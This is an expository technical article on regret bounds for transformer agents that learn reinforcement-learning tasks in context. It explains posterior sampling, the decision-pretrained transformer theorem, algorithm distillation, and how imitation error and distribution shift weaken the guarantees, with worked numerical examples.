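# Regret guarantees for language-model agents that assume in-context learning is posterior sampling

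## Regret, Bayesian regret and posterior sampling

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, a regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much reward an agent loses while it is learning about its environment. Since 2023, researchers have proved such guarantees for agents built on transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. These agents' weights stay fixed, so they learn about a new task only from the record of past actions and rewards in their input. The proofs use an older algorithm called posterior sampling. They assume that pretraining has given the model a probability distribution over tasks (the task prior), that the model updates this distribution correctly on new evidence, and that it chooses actions based on a task drawn at random from the updated distribution. Under these assumptions, theorems about posterior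 sampling apply to the model almost unchanged.

### Bandits, decision processes and three kinds of regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks one action, or arm, from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ and sees a random reward for that arm only. The environment $M$ fixes the mean reward $\mu_M(a)$ of every arm, and the agent starts out ignorant of these means. If $a^*$ is the best arm and $A_t$ the arm picked in round $t$, the regret is

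$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(T)=\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_M(a^*)-\mu_M(A_t)\big)\Big].$$

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) adds consequences. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions. An action taken in a state yields a reward between 0 and 1 and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. After $H$ steps the episode ends and the agent starts again. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state and step, its value $V_M^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of one episode, and $V_M^{*}$ is the value of the best policy. An agent that follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ has, after $K$ episodes, the regret

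$$\mathrm{Reg}_M(K)=\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_M^{*}-V_M^{\pi_k}\big)\Big].$$

With one state and $H=1$, this reduces to the bandit case. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes regret as the loss from using a learning policy instead of one that was optimal from the start, which makes it a demanding standard in both cases.

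So far the environment is a single fixed one. Bayesian regret averages over environments drawn from a prior $\rho$, and worst-case regret takes the largest value over a class $\mathcal{M}$ (here $n$ stands for the number of rounds or episodes):

$$\mathrm{BReg}_\rho(n)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_M(n)\big],\qquad \mathrm{WReg}(n)=\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\mathrm{Reg}_M(n).$$

Bayesian regret is an average over environments, so a worst-case bound over every environment in the prior's support also bounds the Bayesian regret. A bound on Bayesian regret gives a much weaker guarantee for individual environments. If an environment has prior probability $p$, its regret is at most $\mathrm{BReg}_\rho/p$, so the guarantee is a thousand times looser for a task with prior probability 1/1000, and there is no guarantee for a task with prior probability zero. Some theorems do bound the regret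 of posterior sampling in a fixed environment. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) proved that on any two-armed bandit whose arms differ by $\Delta$, the regret is of order $\ln T/\Delta+1/\Delta^3$. But such results fix one convenient prior in advance, and nobody chooses a language model's prior that way.

The most important property of a regret bound is how fast it grows with $T$. Consider a bandit in which arm 1 is known to pay 1 with probability 0.5, while arm 2 pays 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.1, each equally likely. The expected reward of arm 2 is therefore 0.45. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the higher expected reward, picks arm 1, learns nothing about arm 2, and so picks arm 1 forever. In half of the environments it loses 0.3 in every round, so its Bayesian regret is $0.15\,T$. This regret is linear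 because the expected loss per round never shrinks. Greedy agents get stuck in less contrived cases too. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) reports ten thousand simulated runs of a three-armed bandit in which the greedy algorithm's loss per round failed to vanish, whereas that of posterior sampling did vanish.

By contrast, under a bound of the form $C\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, which goes to zero. If each pull of the wrong arm adds $\Delta$ to the regret, the agent pulls it at most $C\sqrt{T}/\Delta$ times in expectation. The agent may never stop making this mistake, but the expected share of rounds in which it does so goes to zero.

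### Posterior sampling

The algorithm goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson on allocating treatments in medical trials, as *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts, and in bandits it bears his name. It starts from a prior over environments and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the posterior, that is, the prior updated by Bayes' rule on everything seen so far.
2. Draw one environment at random from the posterior.
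3. Work out the best action, or in an MDP the best policy, for the environment drawn.
4. Carry it out for one round or one whole episode, and add what happened to the history.

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In the first, arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2; in the second the numbers are swapped. Before any evidence the sampler draws each task half the time, so it picks each arm half the time. Say it picks arm 1 and the arm pays. By Bayes' rule

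$$P(\text{first task}\mid\text{success on arm 1})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

The sampler next draws the first task with probability 0.8, and arm 1 is best in that task, so it picks arm 1 with probability 0.8. A second success on arm 1 would raise the posterior to 16/17, about 0.94, and a failure would bring it back to 0.5. Exploration fades by itself as the evidence piles up, with no separate rule for it. (In this particular example a greedy agent would do fine, because either arm reveals equally much about the task. In the earlier one, with the safe arm, it matters that the sampler starts by trying arm 2 half the time.)

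Both of the classical proofs rest on one observation about this procedure. Given the history, the true task is the first one with probability 0.8, and the sampled task is also the first one with probability 0.8. The two are separate draws and they agree only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), but they have the same distribution. Write $M^*$ for the true environment, $M_k$ for the sampled one and $D_k$ for the history. Then for any function $g$ that the history determines,

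$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid D_k]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid D_k].$$

### The theorem for Markov decision processes

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that if the agent's prior is the distribution from which the environment really comes, posterior sampling over $T=KH$ steps has Bayesian regret

$$O\big(HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\big).$$

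The difficulty in any such proof is that regret compares the agent with an optimal policy that it has never seen. The identity removes that policy. Take $g(M)=V_M^*$, the best achievable value in $M$. In expectation $V_{M^*}^*$ equals $V_{M_k}^*$, and since the agent follows the policy that is optimal for the sampled environment, $V_{M_k}^*=V_{M_k}^{\pi_k}$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M^*}^*-V_{M^*}^{\pi_k}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}^{\pi_k}-V_{M^*}^{\pi_k}\big].$$

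The right-hand side compares the value of one policy, the one the agent runs, in two environments. Osband and colleagues then expanded this difference into a sum of one-step prediction errors along the states that the agent visits. They bounded the errors using a confidence set around the observed frequencies, with a width of order $\sqrt{S/N}$ (up to logarithms) for a state and action tried $N$ times. Standard concentration results imply that the true environment lies in this set with high probability. The sampled environment lies in it with the same probability, by a second use of the identity. The widths shrink with repeated visits and sum to order $S\sqrt{AT}$ over a run, and an error in one step can reduce later reward by at most $H$. The algorithm never computes the confidence sets, which are used only in the proof.

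The theorem bounds how regret grows with time, but its constants are too large to predict the regret of a short run. Osband and colleagues simulated RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent has to swim against the current to reach the large reward. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, posterior sampling lost about 69 units of reward, against 1,260 for UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best about whatever it has not tried. For a problem of this size, the explicit constant in their appendix gives a bound of about 318,000. Only the orders of magnitude are comparable, because RiverSwim is one environment and the theorem averages over a prior. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no agent can lose more than 10,000 in this time, and the bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per step only after some 16 million steps.

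Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, later reduced the factor $S$ in the rate to $\sqrt{S}$, though under a restricted kind of prior. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction and proved a bound whose leading term is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best possible rate for environments whose rules may change from step to step within an episode. The prior may have any form, but the regret is averaged over that same prior, so the bound does not cover an agent whose prior differs from the distribution that generates the environment. Goo and Hong also assume exact sampling from the posterior and exact planning, and they note that exact inference may be hard for a general prior.

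### The information ratio

For bandits there is a second route, which dispenses with confidence sets. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, compared what the agent loses in a round with what it learns. Let $r_t$ be the expected loss in round $t$ given the history, and $I_t$ the expected information that the round yields about which arm is best, measured as the expected fall in the entropy (the uncertainty) of $A^*$, the identity of the best arm. The information ratio is

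$$\Gamma_t=\frac{r_t^2}{I_t}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) glosses it as roughly a cost per bit of information about the optimum. If $\Gamma_t\le\bar\Gamma$ in every round, then

$$\mathrm{BReg}_\rho(T)\le\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\,T},$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)$ is the entropy of the best arm under the prior. The proof is short. By definition $r_t=\sqrt{\Gamma_tI_t}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these square roots by $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\sum_tI_t}$ in expectation. And the total information gained can't exceed the uncertainty that was there at the start.

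Nothing in that argument is special to posterior sampling. The special part is the proof that its ratio stays small, and here the identity comes in again, in the form $P(A_t=a\mid D_t)=P(A^*=a\mid D_t)$: the agent picks each arm exactly as often as that arm is likely to be best. The expected loss then becomes

$$r_t=\sum_a P(A^*=a)\big(\mathbb{E}[R_a\mid A^*=a]-\mathbb{E}[R_a]\big),$$

with all probabilities conditional on the history and $R_a$ the reward of arm $a$. Each bracket measures how far the news that arm $a$ is best would shift the reward expected from it. If the shift is large, then pulling the arm is informative, and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in means by a divergence between distributions, makes this exact. The result is $\Gamma_t\le|\mathcal{A}|/2$ and so a regret of at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\,T/2}$.

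In the example with two tasks, the first round has an expected regret of 0.3 and yields 0.193 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The information ratio, which is the squared expected regret divided by the information gained, is therefore 0.47, below the permitted maximum of 1. The bound on total regret is $\sqrt{0.693\,T}$, about 8.3 after 100 rounds and 83 after 10,000. The greedy agent with the safe arm loses 0.15 in every round and learns nothing, so its ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The entropy term also makes the theorem attractive for pretrained models, because good background knowledge lowers the bound. If the prior put 90% on one of the two tasks, the bound after 100 rounds would fall from 8.3 to 5.7.

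### In-context learning as implicit inference

None of this mentions neural networks. The link comes from in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given a list of names each followed by a nationality, and then Marie Curie's name, the language model GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is in effect doing Bayesian inference, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with being the first to read it so. On their account every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and a model that predicts the next word well has to infer the concept. Its prediction from a prompt is then

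$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta,$$

an average over concepts $\theta$ weighted by their posterior. As the examples accumulate, the posterior settles on the right concept.

Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes with unobserved states. Prompts are unusual under the pretraining distribution because real documents don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. The theorem holds when the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from these jumps between examples. It also assumes that the model's output equals the true conditional distribution of the pretraining data (the exact-fit assumption) and that the prompt's concept belongs to the pretraining family.

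Their experiments bear on both assumptions. They trained small models on 1,000 synthetic documents built from five concepts, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. In-context learning failed on five new concepts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. This alone doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under the pretraining distribution, so even an exact calculation could depend on their order. A comparison between architectures casts more doubt on an exact fit. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached nearly equal validation losses (1.33 and 1.35), but their in-context accuracies were 81% and 96%. Models with similarly low pretraining losses can evidently behave quite differently on prompts that are rare in pretraining.

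This hypothesis is also not enough for a regret bound, because the prediction given by the integral above averages over tasks, whereas posterior sampling draws one. An agent that predicts rewards with this average and takes the arm with the highest prediction is the greedy agent again. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training the decision-pretrained transformer to predict optimal actions, so that sampling from its prediction is posterior sampling.

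### The assumptions behind a language-model guarantee

Applying either classical theorem to a language-model agent requires five assumptions, each used at a specific step in the proofs.

1. The prior is right. The tasks that the agent meets come from the same distribution as the task prior that pretraining induced. Without this the true and the sampled environment differ in distribution from the first round, and what remains of the guarantees depends on how wrong the prior is.

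2. The update is exact. After every history that the agent can reach, the model's implied beliefs are the true posterior. Low average error on pretraining data is not enough, because an agent's own mistakes may lead it to histories that were rare in training. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, report that trained decision transformers consistently fail two conditions that any such sampler must meet.

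3. The agent samples. It neither averages over the posterior nor takes the likeliest task. Always choosing the model's most probable action, a common setting for language models, turns the 0.8 of the two-task example into 1. In an MDP the agent must also stick to one draw for a whole episode.

4. Planning is optimal for the environment drawn. The 2013 proof replaces $V_{M_k}^*$ by $V_{M_k}^{\pi_k}$, and if the agent's policy falls short of the optimum by $\varepsilon$ in each episode, the bound gains a term $\varepsilon K$, which is linear.

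5. The agent conditions on its full history. An agent that forgets can still sample correctly given what it remembers, but its counts $N$ stop growing, the confidence widths stop shrinking, and information that it has already paid for in regret drops out of the account.

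## The proof that a transformer trained on optimal actions samples from a posterior

To train their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict optimal actions, Lee and colleagues built each example in three steps:

1. Draw a task $M$ from a distribution $\rho$ over tasks.
2. Let some policy act in $M$ and record the interactions as a dataset $D$. The policy can be as crude as random actions.
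3. Draw a state $s$ and label it with $a^*=\pi_M^*(s)$, the action that the optimal policy for $M$ takes there. A bandit has only one state, so there the label is simply the best arm.

The transformer takes $s$ and $D$ as input and outputs a probability $q(a\mid s,D)$ for every action. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log q(a^*\mid s,D)$, summed over all prefixes of $D$, so the model learns from both short and long records. Building the training examples requires the solution to every task, but $M$ is never an input to the model.

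In a new task, the dataset $D$ starts empty. The agent draws its actions from $q$ and adds each finished episode to $D$, while the weights stay fixed.

### Why the minimiser is a posterior

Take all the training examples that share the same $s$ and $D$. Their labels can differ, because different tasks can produce the same record. The expected loss on these examples is

$$-\sum_a P(a^*=a\mid s,D)\log q(a\mid s,D),$$

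which equals the entropy of the labels plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from their distribution to $q$. The entropy does not depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. So the minimiser is

$$q(a\mid s,D)=P(a^*=a\mid s,D)=\int \mathbf{1}[\pi_M^*(s)=a]\;P(M\mid D)\,dM,$$

the posterior probability that $a$ is the optimal action. Thompson sampling picks $a$ with exactly this probability. In a bandit, then, drawing an action from $q$ is Thompson sampling, even though no step of the program computes a posterior over tasks or draws a task from it.

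The earlier example with two tasks, in which the better arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, shows this in numbers. Suppose that each training record holds one pull of a randomly chosen arm. Among the records that show a success on arm 1, 80% come from the first task, so 80% carry the label "arm 1". A model that gives arm 1 the probability $q$ has an average loss on these records of

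$$-0.8\ln q-0.2\ln(1-q).$$

This is 0.693 at $q=0.5$, 0.500 at $q=0.8$ and 0.929 at $q=0.99$. The minimum is at 0.8, the posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence enough that predicting the true probability minimises the expected loss.

The agent has to sample its action from the model's output distribution. Suppose that in the earlier example with the safe arm, the second arm is good with prior probability 0.4. A perfectly trained model gives that arm a probability of 0.4, so an agent that always takes the most likely action never tries it and loses 0.12 per round on average forever. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) similarly proves that a rule that is optimal for predicting the best action can still have linear regret, because the agent's choices determine which data it sees,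 and its posterior may never converge to the truth.

### From one action to a whole episode

In an MDP, sampling each action separately from the right distribution given $D$ isn't enough, because the actions in an episode must all follow the same task's policy. Suppose a corridor has a reward either ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, with equal probability, and episodes last ten steps. Posterior sampling draws one side and walks there, so one episode is enough to locate the reward. A model conditioned only on $D$ and the current position gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each at every step, so it wanders at random and reaches an end in only one episode out of 512 on average.

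For their theorem, Lee and colleagues therefore added to each training example a list $\xi$ of states, drawn without regard to the task, each paired with the action that $\pi_M^*$ takes there. In a new task, $\xi$ holds the states and actions of the current episode so far. In the corridor, a first step to the left is then evidence that the policy being followed is the one for a reward on the left, so the model keeps going left.

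Theorem 1 applies to this modified version. For any task $M_c$ and any record $D$, it equates two distributions over the states and actions of an episode in $M_c$: the one that the model produces, and the one that posterior sampling with prior $\rho$ produces. It has three assumptions:

- Exact fit. The model's output equals the true conditional distribution of the training data for every $s$, $D$ and $\xi$.
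- Sufficient support. The training data cover enough states and records for all these conditional distributions to be well defined.
- Compliance. Whatever policy collected $D$ chose each action using only the current state and the part of $D$ recorded before it. It had no other information about the task.

The proof begins with the posterior over tasks. Let $c$ be the probability with which the collecting policy chose an action, and $D_{<j}$ the record before interaction $j$. For a compliant policy,

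$$P(D\mid M)\propto\prod_j c(a_j\mid s_j,D_{<j})\;P_M(r_j,s_j'\mid s_j,a_j).$$

The factors $c$ are the same for every task, so they cancel in Bayes' rule for $P(M\mid D)$. This leaves a distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the observed rewards and transitions, which is the posterior that posterior sampling uses. The first action of the episode therefore has the same distribution under both procedures.

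For later actions the proof goes by induction. Suppose that posterior sampling has drawn a task $M_k$ and followed its optimal policy for $h-1$ steps. An observer who sees only those steps can rule out every task whose optimal policy would have acted differently:

$$P(M_k=M\mid D,\xi_{h-1})\propto P(M\mid D)\prod_{i<h}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi_M^*(s_i)].$$

The states visited along the way give no information about which task was drawn, because the real environment $M_c$ produced them regardless of the task. The modified training data lead to the same formula, since their states are also independent of the task and their actions also come from $\pi_M^*$. Under the exact-fit assumption, the model's next action therefore has the distribution given by this formula, and by induction the same holds for every step to the end of the episode.

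The proof applies to any model that meets its three assumptions, even a lookup table, and it concerns only the distribution of actions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) cites the theorem as rigorous support for the view that the trained network implicitly forms a posterior, samples a task and follows that task's policy. Lee and colleagues proved only that an ideal model acts as if it did this, not that these steps happen inside the network. The proof assumes an exact fit, so it can't show that any actual training run achieves one. Lee and colleagues support this assumption with a standard result that the average error over the training distribution vanishes as the data grow without limit. But a guarantee about the average over training records is weaker than equality for every record, and real training data are finite.

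### The regret bounds

Once the two procedures behave identically, any bound for posterior sampling carries over. For finite MDPs Lee and colleagues inserted the 2013 theorem of Osband and colleagues, with $T=KH$ steps, and obtained Corollary 6.2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho_{\text{test}}}\big[\mathrm{Reg}_M(K)\big]\le\tilde{O}\big(C\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}\big).$$

Here $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors, and $C$ is an upper bound on the ratio of any task's probability in testing to its probability in training. If the test and training distributions are the same, $C=1$.

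As with RiverSwim, the bound is far too loose to predict the regret of a short run. Dark Room, a navigation task described below, has 100 states, 5 actions and episodes of 100 steps. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for 40 episodes is about 1.4 million units of reward, but no agent can lose more than 4,000. The bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 5 million episodes. Goo and Hong's sharper bound has an extra term of order $S^2AH^2$, which stays above that maximum for about as long.

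Corollary 6.3 is about linear bandits, where the mean reward of arm $a$ is $\langle w,\phi(a)\rangle$ for a fixed list of features $\phi(a)$ and an unknown vector $w$ of dimension $d$. Lee and colleagues collect the training data with ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats the arms as unrelated. Over $T$ rounds, the ideal DPT still has a Bayesian regret bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, compared with $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ for Thompson sampling. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one algorithm beats the other. All the training tasks are linear, so the task prior contains the linear structure, and exact posterior sampling uses it without being given $\phi$. In the matching experiment, with ten arms and $d=2$, DPT clearly outperformed the Thompson sampling that had produced its data and came close to LinUCB, which receives the features in advance.

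### How the data were collected

Proposition 6.4 also follows from the cancellation of the factors $c$. If two compliant policies can produce the same set of records, training on data from either yields the same ideal model. In the two-task example, a collector that pulls arm 1 nine times out of ten produces many more records of arm 1 than a uniform collector. But among the records that show one success on arm 1, 80% have the label "arm 1" with either collector.

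Expert demonstrations break this, because an expert acts on knowledge that is not in the record. Suppose the collector in the two-task example pulls the better arm half the time and a random arm otherwise. It then pulls arm 1 with probability 0.75 in the first task and 0.25 in the second, so observing a pull of arm 1 triples the odds that arm 1 is better, even before the reward is seen. After a success on arm 1, the share of labels for arm 1 is 12/13, so a model that fits the data exactly will output about 0.92, while the true posterior is 0.8.

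When such a model collects its own data, the error compounds. The agent's first pull is a coin flip, but the model updates on it as if an expert had chosen it. Suppose arm 1 is the worse arm. Each pull of arm 1 multiplies the odds that it is the better arm by 3 for the choice, and then by 4 after a success (probability 0.2) or by 1/4 after a failure (probability 0.8). On average, the logarithm of the odds changes by $\ln 3-0.6\ln 4\approx+0.27$ per pull. The odds on arm 1 therefore tend to grow as the agent pulls it, so with positive probability the agent settles on that arm for good, and its Bayesian regret is linear.

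The same tendency helps when a fixed dataset does contain expert choices. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on expert-biased bandit data, then tested it and the original model on datasets with varying shares of expert actions. The second model did better on the expert-biased datasets and behaved like the lower-confidence-bound rule. That rule picks the arm with the best pessimistic estimate, so it favours arms that appear often in the data. The original model continued to resemble Thompson sampling.

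### The experiments of 2023

The main bandit experiment used five arms, with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3. Lee and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on 100,000 examples with up to 500 interactions each, and tested it on 200 new tasks. Over 500 rounds, its cumulative regret matched that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, which picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The transformer still did well when they changed the noise level or replaced the Gaussian rewards with rewards of 0 or 1.

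This is good evidence that predicting optimal actions can produce an agent that explores, which was far from obvious in advance. It is weaker evidence for posterior sampling. UCB chooses actions quite differently from Thompson sampling but had about the same regret, so we can't tell from a regret curve which of the two a network resembles. The Thompson sampling in the comparison also used a Gaussian prior although the true means were uniform, so it wasn't quite the theorem's ideal sampler. The violations that Chen and colleagues later found occurred even in models whose performance was close to that of Thompson sampling.

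For MDPs the main test was Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid with one invisible goal. The agent knows its own position and collects a reward of 1 for every step on the goal. Lee and colleagues trained on 80 goals, with data from random walks, and held out the other 20 for testing. Given one 100-step random walk, which earned 1.1 on average, DPT earned 61.5 on the held-out goals. An agent that knew the goal would earn more than 80, since no square is more than 18 steps away, but many random walks never touch the goal, so DPT can't learn from them where it is. When the agent collected its own data over 40 episodes, DPT on average solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation, the main rival method. PPO, a standard algorithm that starts from scratch in each task, made no significant progress in that time.

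The theorem doesn't cover these results, for two reasons. First, the model in the experiments did not receive the history of the current episode. Lee and colleagues call this version "a convenient approximation" for MDPs and list the gap from true posterior sampling among their limitations. The omission matters less in Dark Room than in the corridor, because 100 steps leave plenty of time for wandering. Second, the held-out goals had probability zero in training, so no finite $C$ exists for them. No record in the training distribution has a reward on one of those squares, so an exact fit to that distribution doesn't determine how the model responds to such a record. The network must have generalised from neighbouring goals, which is useful, but the proof doesn't account for it.

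Another practical obstacle is the need for optimal labels. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on labels and records from PPO agents, and it performed about as well. Excerpts from a PPO agent's training are not strictly compliant, because the agent's actions depend on earlier experience that the excerpts leave out.

### Algorithm distillation

The rival method predates DPT by a year and uses different labels. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its whole history in each, from early mistakes to final skill. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. To predict well, the model has to reproduce the algorithm's improvement as well as its skill. Models trained on expert episodes alone mostly failed to learn in new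 tasks. In the paper's version of Dark Room, the model became a near-optimal learner only once its context spanned two to four episodes.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts DPT and algorithm distillation into one framework. It proves that supervised training leads a model to imitate the labelling policy averaged over everything the record doesn't determine. DPT's labels depend on the hidden task, and averaging them over the posterior gives Thompson sampling. The labels in algorithm distillation depend only on the record, so there is nothing to average, and the ideal model copies the source algorithm and has the same regret. If the source is poor, more histories don't help. Suppose an agent pulls arms at random in the two-task example and both methods train on its records. The distilled model also pulls at random and loses 0.3 per round forever, whereas the ideal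 DPT becomes a Thompson sampler.

Laskin and colleagues nevertheless report that their distilled models learned from less data than the source algorithms did. They attribute much of this to how they recorded the histories. In the Dark Room experiments, 100 copies of the agent learned in parallel and shared what they learned. Each saved history followed a single copy, which improved quickly because it also learned from the other 99. With a single copy as the source, they got a similar gain by keeping only every tenth episode. In both cases the saved actions depend on experience missing from the record. The equality between the ideal model and its source assumes that the source acts on the record alone, so it does not cover these histories.

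## What imperfect training adds to the regret bound

A model that fits its training distribution exactly has the same regret bound as posterior sampling. No finite training run achieves an exact fit, so a trained model's action probabilities differ somewhat from those of the algorithm it imitates. This difference, called the imitation error, matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, because an agent's wrong action becomes part of the history from which it chooses the next one.

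### How small errors add up

Suppose that after every history the model's action distribution is within total variation distance $e$ of the target algorithm's, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most $e$. The target can be posterior sampling or any other algorithm. We can then pair the two algorithms' random draws so that, given the same history, they pick the same action with probability at least $1-e$.

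Now imagine a chain of agents. Agent $t$ follows the target for the first $t$ rounds and the model from then on, so agent $T$ is the target and agent 0 is the model. Agents $t$ and $t-1$ differ only in round $t$. With probability at least $1-e$ they take the same action there, and then the rest of the run is the same too. Otherwise, with rewards between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most the reward of the $T-t+1$ rounds that remain. Adding up the links of the chain gives

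$$\text{extra regret}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}e\,(T-t+1)=e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $T=500$ and an error of $e=0.001$ at every history, the added term is about 125. The usual order of regret for five arms, $\sqrt{5\times500}$, is 50. To keep a square-root rate by this argument, $e$ has to shrink like $T^{-3/2}$. At $T=500$, keeping the added term to 50 requires an error of at most about 0.0004 at every history.

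The bound is nearly tight in some environments. If an agent earns 1 per round until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards, an error rate of 0.001 loses it about 107 on average over 500 rounds. In a bandit, a wrong pull doesn't change the arms, so it directly loses at most one round's reward. The expected direct loss is then at most $eT$, or 0.5 for the same error rate and number of rounds, though wrong pulls can add to the loss by affecting later choices. But even $eT$ grows linearly with $T$, so at a fixed error rate it eventually exceeds any square-root bound.

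### The theorem of Lin, Bai and Mei

Lin, Bai and Mei bound the imitation error itself. In their framework two algorithms produce the training data. The context algorithm $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ acts in each task and so generates a trajectory $D_T$. The expert algorithm $\mathrm{Alg}_E$ labels every round with a recommended action, and it may know the task $M$ and even the later part of the trajectory. The transformer has neither piece of information, so the most it can learn is the reduced expert,

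$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(\cdot\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E^t(\cdot\mid D_T,M)\mid D_{t-1},s_t\big].$$

The expectation is over tasks drawn from the prior and trajectories generated by the context algorithm. As before, the result is Thompson sampling for DPT and the source algorithm for algorithm distillation.

Training selects, from a class $\Theta$ of transformers, the one that gives the labels on $n$ trajectories the highest likelihood. Theorem 6 is about the total reward over $T$ rounds, averaged over the prior, with each reward between $-1$ and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model and the reduced expert differ by at most

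$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}_\Theta T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified universal constant. This amount adds directly to the reduced expert's Bayesian regret. Its terms are:

- The number of trajectories, $n$. Each comes from a freshly drawn task, and four times as many halve the first term in the bracket.
- The covering number, $\mathcal{N}_\Theta$. This is how many algorithms it takes to approximate every algorithm in the class, to within $1/(nT)^2$ in the log-probability of each action after each history. It measures the capacity of the class, so larger networks need more data.
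- The realisability error, $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$. It measures how badly the best transformer in the class fits the reduced expert, and more data doesn't reduce it.
- The distribution ratio, $\mathcal{R}$. It measures how much likelier the reduced expert's trajectories are under the reduced expert than under the context algorithm.
- The squared horizon, $T^2$. One factor $T$ counts the rounds in which an error can occur, and the other is the reward that each error can cost.

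The proof uses the same chain of agents. Standard theory for maximum likelihood bounds the average error on histories from the training data. But agent $t$ has followed the target up to round $t$, so the proof must bound the error on histories that the target would produce. Converting the first bound into the second introduces the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$.

The bound is too large to be informative in Lin, Bai and Mei's own bandit experiments. They trained a network with 8 layers, 4 attention heads and an embedding dimension of 32 on 100,000 trajectories of 200 rounds. Their bound on $\log\mathcal{N}_\Theta$ grows at least as fast as layers² × heads × dimension², which is 262,144 here. Even with $\mathcal{R}=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem allows an extra regret of about 65,000, although regret over 200 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1 cannot exceed 200. The trained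 networks had far lower regret than the theorem allows. With LinUCB as both context algorithm and expert, the network had about the same regret as LinUCB, and with optimal actions as labels it matched Thompson sampling.

### How the distribution ratio explodes

The exact definition is

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho,\;D_T\sim\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right].$$

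In algorithm distillation, the algorithm that generates the training data is also the target, so $\mathcal{R}=1$. Suppose instead that the target is deterministic, like UCB, and the training data come from uniformly random pulls of five arms. In each round, the target chooses its arm with probability 1, while the random policy chooses that same arm with probability 1/5, so the ratio over $T$ rounds is $5^T$. After ten rounds it is 9,765,625, and the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the ratio.

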